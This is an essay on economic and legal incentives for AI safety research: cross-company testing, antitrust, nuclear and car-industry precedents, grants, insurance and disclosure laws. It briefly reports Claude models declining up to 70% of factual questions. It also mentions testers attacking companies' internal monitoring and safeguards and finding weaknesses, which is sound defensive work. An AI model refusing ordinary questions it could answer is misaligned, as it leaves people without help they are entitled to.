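In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

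Each company found faults in the other's models. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, although OpenAI's o3 was generally at least as well behaved as Claude. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but gave more wrong answers.

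The safety-testing exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI gave each company an outside check and showed it the other's testing methods, but not how the other trained its models. It covered only models already on sale, so it could not prevent the release of an unsafe model. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attention from regulators. They may equally have wanted to hide their next products from a competitor. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

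### The 2026 talks and a planned standards body

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane cited airlines as an earlier example of competitors helping each other with safety.

Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies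 had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

The AI companies modelled their proposed standards body on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But most brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law. It can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. At the time of the reports, the AI companies had not said what their body could do to a developer that ignored its standards. Without legal powers, it could refuse to certify that developer, but this would matter only if customers, insurers or governments cared about the certificate.

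It is also unclear whom the standards would cover. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plan, that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to new competitors, especially developers of open models. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, as a centre in the US Department of Commerce already does.

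A standards body could reduce free-riding by requiring each member to reach a certain level of safety using whatever methods it chose, though the body would not pay for research or make anyone share methods. A developer that had relied on others' work would then have to learn to apply it properly. But if the leading companies kept the necessary methods secret, the standard could mainly raise their competitors' costs.

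### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, makes joint research less risky. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects. If the companies notify the government, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, instead of three times that amount. As Felstead explains, the law does not protect agreements to restrict output, which could include a joint decision to delay AI models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) adds that notification suits formal contracts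 better than urgent conversations between researchers. In December 2024, the government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Legal caution seems to have limited cooperation. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been careful even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. But antitrust law is a poor explanation for keeping a safety method secret, because a company can publish a method without an agreement with anyone.

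#### Whether companies need a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Lehane also saw no need for one. The three may have had different agreements in mind. Amodei wanted common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Companies can probably discuss the standards under existing law, but limits on progress look much more like a restriction on output.

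On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for an AI slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone don't prove an agreement, but the case shows why a promise of leniency from federal officials might not reassure the companies, because it would not stop customers from suing.

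The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, could offer more protection. The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about listed dangers, including theft or distillation by China and three other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that people can no longer control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit AI development if they notified the Justice Department first.

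To qualify for the exemption, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce one of the listed risks. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned. Even then, a court could stop the cooperation if the government showed that it was likely to increase the risks overall. The bill would not permit price-fixing or dividing up customers.

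People who helped shape the bill wrote in Just Security that abuse is highly unlikely. But the notices to the Justice Department would be secret, so outside researchers could not check whether a delay was justified. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Claims Journal reported that the chances of any AI proposal passing by the end of 2026 were slim.

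In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on whether AI companies need an exemption to coordinate a slower release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One suggestion was for the Justice Department to reply promptly when companies ask in advance whether it would challenge a plan. ProMarket recommends the same procedure to keep a coalition of AI companies from becoming a front for a cartel.

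One expert was troubled by weighing safety against lost competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision that rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Another expert warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. The Chamber asked about slowing the release of new capabilities, so the answers are less relevant to agreements that only share research.

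### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the fault after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, was not damaged. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had received no clear warning from the earlier incident and made a similar mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

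The companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It studies faults at each plant and sends the lessons to the others. It also inspects each plant about every two years, with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. The teams watch people work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice and give the plant an overall rating.

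INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant does badly must face the leaders of every other company. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in the 1990s, described the companies as hostages of each other. They feared that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and close all their plants.

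The companies also had little to lose by helping one another, because most sold electricity in their own territories. A safer plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Pennsylvania. In the four-developer model's terms, r was negative, so sharing strengthened their incentive to do safety work.

Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant did not improve enough. In 1987 the federal regulator shut it down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed harder for changes in management, and the company's top two executives left the following year. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's power to step in.

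The average number of unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. INPO was not solely responsible, because the regulator also imposed stricter rules after the accident. Competition did not obviously undo the progress. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety had not worsened at plants sold to independent power companies when states deregulated electricity. Those companies competed, but their customers still had little reason to choose electricity based on reactor safety.

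### The carmakers' pact

In 1955 the main American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over the technology and had agreed to introduce it only on common dates.

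For example, the government alleged that the carmakers could have fitted all their 1962 models with a device that recycles gases escaping from the engine, but agreed to wait until 1963. It also alleged that they agreed in 1964 to tell California that exhaust controls would not be ready until the 1967 models. That June, California approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which triggered a legal requirement for exhaust controls on 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could equip those models with their own systems.

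The companies settled the case in 1969, before trial, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement ended the patent agreement, barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls, and required them to license the patents covered by the agreement to anyone for free. The allegations were never proved, but the events in California suggest that competition from outside the group made the carmakers move faster.

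Car buyers gained little from cleaner exhaust, since other people breathed most of it. A carmaker's main commercial reason to invent a better device was to be ahead of its rivals when the law required one. Suppose its profit depends only on how far it is ahead, so that v and r are both 1. Each company then does 1 unit of research when there is no leakage, but none when sharing is complete, because no company can get ahead. Joint budgets don't help, because the companies' combined profit is highest when none of them does any research.

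The pact could also have saved money by preventing duplicated work. Patents alone would not have made buyers want the devices. The alleged agreement on installation dates did more harm than the sharing, because without it a company could still have gained a few months' advantage by installing a shared device first.

### Which precedent fits AI developers

The two cases differ in what companies gained from being ahead and in what they agreed to do. AI developers have something in common with the companies in both.

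| | Nuclear operators | Carmakers, as alleged | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from being safer than rivals | Little | An advantage when the law changes | Customers who notice everyday failures |
| Harm from a rival's accident or pollution | Could close the whole industry | Little commercial harm | Large for a catastrophe, uncertain otherwise |
| Subject of the agreement | Lessons, good practice and inspections | Patents and the timing of new devices | Attacks and dangers, with standards planned |
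| Outside pressure | A regulator that can close plants | California and independent manufacturers | A few state laws, customers and outside evaluators |

For catastrophic risks, AI developers are more like the nuclear operators, since a disaster at one company could harm them all. With the values used earlier for such risks (v at 0.2 and r at zero), increasing β from 0.2 to 1 raises each developer's safety from 0.32 to 0.80 without reducing anyone's research. The companies lose little by sharing, and the Forum's agreement already covers several of these risks.

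Everyday failures resemble car exhaust in one respect, because a developer can gain by being ahead of its rivals in preventing them. Complete sharing ends the research in the carmaker example. It probably would not do so here, because customers also pay for safety that protects them, but it could still reduce the research. An agreement not to introduce better safeguards before a set date would be much worse, because it would remove the reward for moving first without making any model safer.

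A joint delay of new AI models looks legally similar but can have the opposite purpose. The carmakers allegedly delayed the safety device while they kept selling cars, whereas AI companies propose to delay the product until they have made it safer. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The public would benefit only if the companies used the time for safety work, and an agreement could instead just let them compete less. A minimum standard carries less of this risk because each company can still win customers by exceeding it.

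AI developers have not yet set up inspections like those that made the nuclear agreement more than an exchange of reports. INPO could send experienced operators into every American plant, and a regulator could act when a company ignored them. The Forum publishes no ratings of its members' safety, and SpaceXAI and Chinese developers are not members. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators but have argued over what those evaluators may publish. Customers can't switch developers because of a rating they can't see, so private ratings need not undermine peer pressure among chief executives. But if ratings are private, someone with legal power must be able to see the results and act on them.

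## Subsidies, insurance, liability and disclosure rules

Even if the four developers set their research budgets together, they do much less safety research than would be best for society, because they ignore the benefits to people outside the industry. Governments and philanthropists can close more of that gap in several ways, and each changes a different part of the developers' incentive.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main drawback |
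|---|---|---|
| Grants to outside researchers | Adds research that every developer can use | Developers may do less themselves |
| Subsidies and prizes | Pay a developer for benefits it can't charge for | Someone must define and check the work |
| Liability | Raises v, what a developer earns from its own safety | Pays nothing for helping rivals |
| Compulsory shared insurance | Gives one insurer a stake in every developer's safety | The stake ends at the policy's maximum payout |
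| Disclosure rules | Raise β, the spillover rate | Can discourage research |
| Patents and licences | Let a developer charge rivals for its methods | Slow adoption |

### Grants and prizes

A grant suits research that no company could profit from, because the funder pays in advance and can ask for the results to be public. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started the Alignment Project, which gives grants for alignment research. It began with £15 million and computing power from Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

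Funding averaged about £450,000 per project, with individual grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *The Alignment Project* lists the other sponsors, which include Microsoft, Canadian and Australian government bodies, two British public research funders, and philanthropic organisations such as Schmidt Sciences. AISI's own researchers also advise the recipients, which may pass on some of the skill that papers leave out. In February the government expected to open a second round in the summer, but AISI has since closed applications and said a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it plans other academic grants.

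The Alignment Project also offers venture capital for companies that want to sell alignment products. Unlike a grant funder, an investor needs the company to capture enough of the value of its research to earn a profit, so the company may have to keep its methods secret.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which companies and philanthropists also pay for, is less than half that size. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that over 100 proposals competed for 11 grants in the second round. Most of the money is now spent, and the rest will go to narrow projects on urgent problems, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum took over the fund in 2025 when the original administrator closed, so an industry body now manages grants for independent research on its members' products.

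A prize pays only for success, so it must be larger when a project might fail. In the example at the start, developer A's alignment method cost $10 million and was worth $4 million to A, so a prize of just over $6 million for publishing it would have made the work worthwhile. If the project had an even chance of failing, the prize would have to exceed $16 million for A to expect a gain. The sponsor also has to define success in advance. This is feasible for a tool that must find faults deliberately planted in a model, but much harder for a method meant to keep future systems trustworthy when people can't check their work.

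A subsidy for each unit of company research would change the incentive most directly. In the four-developer model at β = 0.5, a payment of 4.3 per unit raises effort to the best level. A real tax credit would need a legal definition of safety research, and companies would have a reason to stretch that definition to cover work that mainly makes their products more useful.

### Whether grants replace company research

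Public money achieves less if companies respond by cutting their own safety research. In one version of the four-developer model, each further unit of safety is worth 0.2 less to a developer than the one before. If grants add one unit to the safety of every developer's AI model and β is 0.5, each developer cuts its research from 0.47 units to 0.33. Safety rises from 1.17 to 1.83, so a third of the grants' benefit is lost. Grants could instead increase companies' research if companies need their own researchers to use the results.

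OpenAI says that its £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project "complements our internal alignment work", but nobody outside the company can check whether the money came out of a budget that would have paid for safety research anyway. A funder could estimate whether grants helped recipients do more research by comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed a grant. It would need companies' internal budgets to find out whether they cut their own safety research.

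Grants are least likely to displace company research on topics that companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on risks that arise when AI systems interact. Two of the 11 grants in the AI Safety Fund's second round went to this topic, one for overseeing networks of AI agents and one for studying how agents might regulate one another through sanctions. Most of the others concern biological or cyber risks, which frontier developers already test for. Independent tests are still useful there because a company has a reason to choose tests its models pass.

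### Liability

Holding developers liable for the harm their models do makes safety worth more to them. Liability matters most when the victims aren't the developer's customers, because they can't protect themselves by choosing another product. But neither liability nor customers' willingness to pay for safety rewards a developer for making a rival's models safer, so developers would still do much less safety research than is best for society.

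A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could halve that chance. Doing so would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, but would save the company at most $250 million. Cristian Trout discusses this and other limits in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 paper on insurance for frontier AI. A start-up that mainly fears running out of money may take even less care, since it could go bankrupt however safe it was. Companies also have less reason to take care if they expect a government bailout after a disaster.

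The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Trout notes that courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. A developer that already matches its rivals' precautions then gains little from inventing better ones.

According to the studies of other industries that Trout reviews, stronger liability does not always lead to more innovation and sometimes makes little difference to product safety. Courts also handle some harms badly, such as those spread thinly over many people or those with no clear cause.

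### A shared insurer as a research venture

Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI risks (it did not fund the paper), argues that compulsory insurance could pay for safety research that developers neglect. The argument concerns exploratory research in particular. This research mostly produces ideas and algorithms, which leak more easily than physical assets. Its cost comes at the start and doesn't depend on how many people benefit.

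Competition can make safety research unprofitable even if rivals learn nothing from it. For example, suppose a $30 million project would prevent $1 of harm per user in an industry with 80 million users, where developers must pay for all the harm they cause. A single developer serving the whole market would save $80 million, so it would fund the project. If four developers split the market equally, each would save only $20 million, so none would fund it alone.

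Trout accepts that much safety research is not exploratory, such as companies' steady refinement of RLHF. But many experts doubt that refinements will be enough for more capable systems, and some want AI whose safety can be proved mathematically, which would take scientific breakthroughs. Trout infers from the costs and spillovers of this kind of research that it is undersupplied, but does not measure how much of it companies do.

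An insurer covering all four developers would save the full $80 million, because it would otherwise pay the claims against all of them. It would also have no stake in which developer won the most customers. Competing insurers would face the same problem as the developers, because if one paid to make its customer safer, another could offer that customer a cheaper policy. Trout therefore favours a single insurer, citing research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

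Such an insurer is unlikely to appear by itself. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of about 6–10% of the maximum payout, but that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. The proposed law would require the leading developers to carry $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, with no exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

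The leading developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they failed to agree on one, the government would make insurance companies create a joint underwriting association, which would pool the risk but probably charge more and invest less in prevention. Either insurer could use premiums for safety research, and a mutual could also borrow engineers from its members. No leading developer could leave the scheme and let the others pay. If five developers each paid $200 million a year and the insurer spent a tenth of the total on safety research, the research budget would be $100 million a year, nearly three times the Alignment Project's first round.

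American nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident, plant owners set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, alongside INPO, the institute that inspects their plants. The mutual insures only INPO members, and inspection results affect their premiums. When the accident happened, an investor-owned insurer covered the plants' liability to the public. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals are more effective, but one accident is weak evidence, since nobody knows how many others the older insurer prevented.

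#### Objections

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond its maximum payout. In the earlier example, a $20 million project would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000. An insurer that would lose $2 billion in the catastrophe would save only $20,000 on average. But it would pay $20 million for research that cut the chance of a $2 billion accident by two percentage points, because that would save it $40 million on average. Shared insurance is therefore better suited to funding research that prevents large accidents than research that prevents the very worst ones.

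The insurer would also neglect some of the research that motivates the proposal. Trout concedes that the insurer would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that were unrelated to its customers' existing products. Research on dangerous capabilities and on controlling AI agents that people can't trust would be more likely to benefit.

Insurers would find the risk difficult to price because there has not yet been a catastrophic AI accident to draw data from. They have coped fairly well with dangers they recognised but couldn't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, whereas dangers they had not considered, including business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, caused them ruinous losses. Trout replies that an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks certain precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require more than a password to log in. It could also base premiums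 on rough measures such as the scale of a company's operations.

Insurance can make developers less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might oppose research that raised the industry's standard of care, since its customers would then be liable more often. Trout therefore recommends strict liability. Private oversight could also weaken the case for building expertise in government, although the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked partly because a federal regulator could step in.

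### What disclosure laws make public

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York will begin enforcing its RAISE Act in January 2027. Their main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

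The table draws on California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the European code, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a comparison of the two state laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of its catastrophic risks | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
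| What they may leave out | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| What officials see in confidence | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | The full framework and, on request, detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards |

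Under both state laws, a developer that redacts information must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Davis Polk, another law firm, points out that the RAISE Act allows only "necessary" redactions. The developer is the first to decide what is necessary, and a reader who can't see the missing text will struggle to challenge that decision.

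The exceptions cover much of the knowledge that would help a competitor. A trade secret is valuable because rivals don't know it, so a method that makes one developer's model safer than a rival's is a natural candidate for trade secret protection. The basic requirements seldom call for disclosing such methods anyway. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" reducing risk, but not to explain its techniques in enough detail for others to use them. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the law for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

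The laws also require little disclosure beyond what the leading companies had already published. The California Legislature noted in SB 53 that publishing frameworks was already standard practice among major developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that state bills close to industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. The laws still matter for companies that had published less, and they make it harder for any company to abandon its framework quietly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

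#### Policies or usable methods

A safety framework explains how a company decides when a model is too dangerous and what it will do then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies differ, for example, on whether their strongest response is to pause development or to delete the model. A rival could copy such a rule quickly, but building a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions without blocking students' ordinary ones is much harder. A framework that only promises such a filter does little to help a rival build one.

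*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Companies tended to promise future safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, most described open research questions rather than safeguards.

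These scores are indirect evidence about spillovers because they measure commitments to the public, not how much an engineer could learn. They also date from before SB 53 took effect. But a rival can't learn how to build a safeguard from a document that doesn't specify it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticises SB 53 for producing "disclosure of intent" rather than proof of what companies can do.

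Rivals can learn more from one another about management. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A developer could find better rules for audits, risk officers and board oversight in competitors' frameworks without their trade secrets.

Lawmakers could require more detail. New York's new AI office can add publication requirements, and safety tests would be a sensible place to start, since a rival can use one without learning how to build a stronger model. The EU code already encourages companies to share testing methods. But compulsory sharing can reduce research. In the four-developer model, raising β from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts each developer's research from 0.88 units to 0.52, although every developer's AI still becomes safer.

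#### Confidential disclosure

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that companies publish summaries about the models they use in their own research and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. The public would learn, for example, that a model writes training data, while an expert could examine where in the process it does so. Some facts could be risky to publish even without technical detail. If one developer announced that it had moved much of its computing power to automated research, a rival might speed up its own automated research.

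Giving outside testers confidential access can make a model safer. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses. British and American government testers also attacked unreleased safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI and found weaknesses, and the companies then strengthened the safeguards.

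These arrangements don't raise β by themselves, because B learns nothing from a report that only a regulator reads. But officials who see several companies' safeguards could tell B that its filter is weaker than the others, without revealing how A's works. From 2028, New York's AI office will publish an annual summary of serious incidents, with names and trade secrets removed. Developers could learn from one another's accidents through these summaries, much as nuclear operators do through INPO.

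### Patents and paid licences

A patent would let A publish a safety method and still charge B for using it. There seems to be no public count of patents on AI safety methods, and there is no sign that anyone paid for a licence in the best-documented cases of copying, such as the use of Constitutional AI by Google and DeepSeek. Patents fit this kind of work poorly because A would struggle to prove that B had used a patented training method inside its data centre, and B might find a slightly different method that the patent didn't cover. Protection normally lasts 20 years from the application, far longer than most AI techniques stay current.

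Charging for a safety method would also slow its spread. A's alignment method was worth $3 million to B and would have spared outsiders $5 million of harm from B's model. If A asked for $4 million, B would refuse and outsiders would remain exposed to that harm. B would accept the price if it were liable for the harm, so licences work better alongside liability. Even with liability, a developer with little money might be unable to afford a licence.

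A government could avoid this by buying the rights and releasing the method to everyone. In 1839 France gave Louis Daguerre a pension in return for his photographic process, then made it public. A patent would make such a purchase easier, because A could let officials study the method before agreeing a price and still keep its rights.
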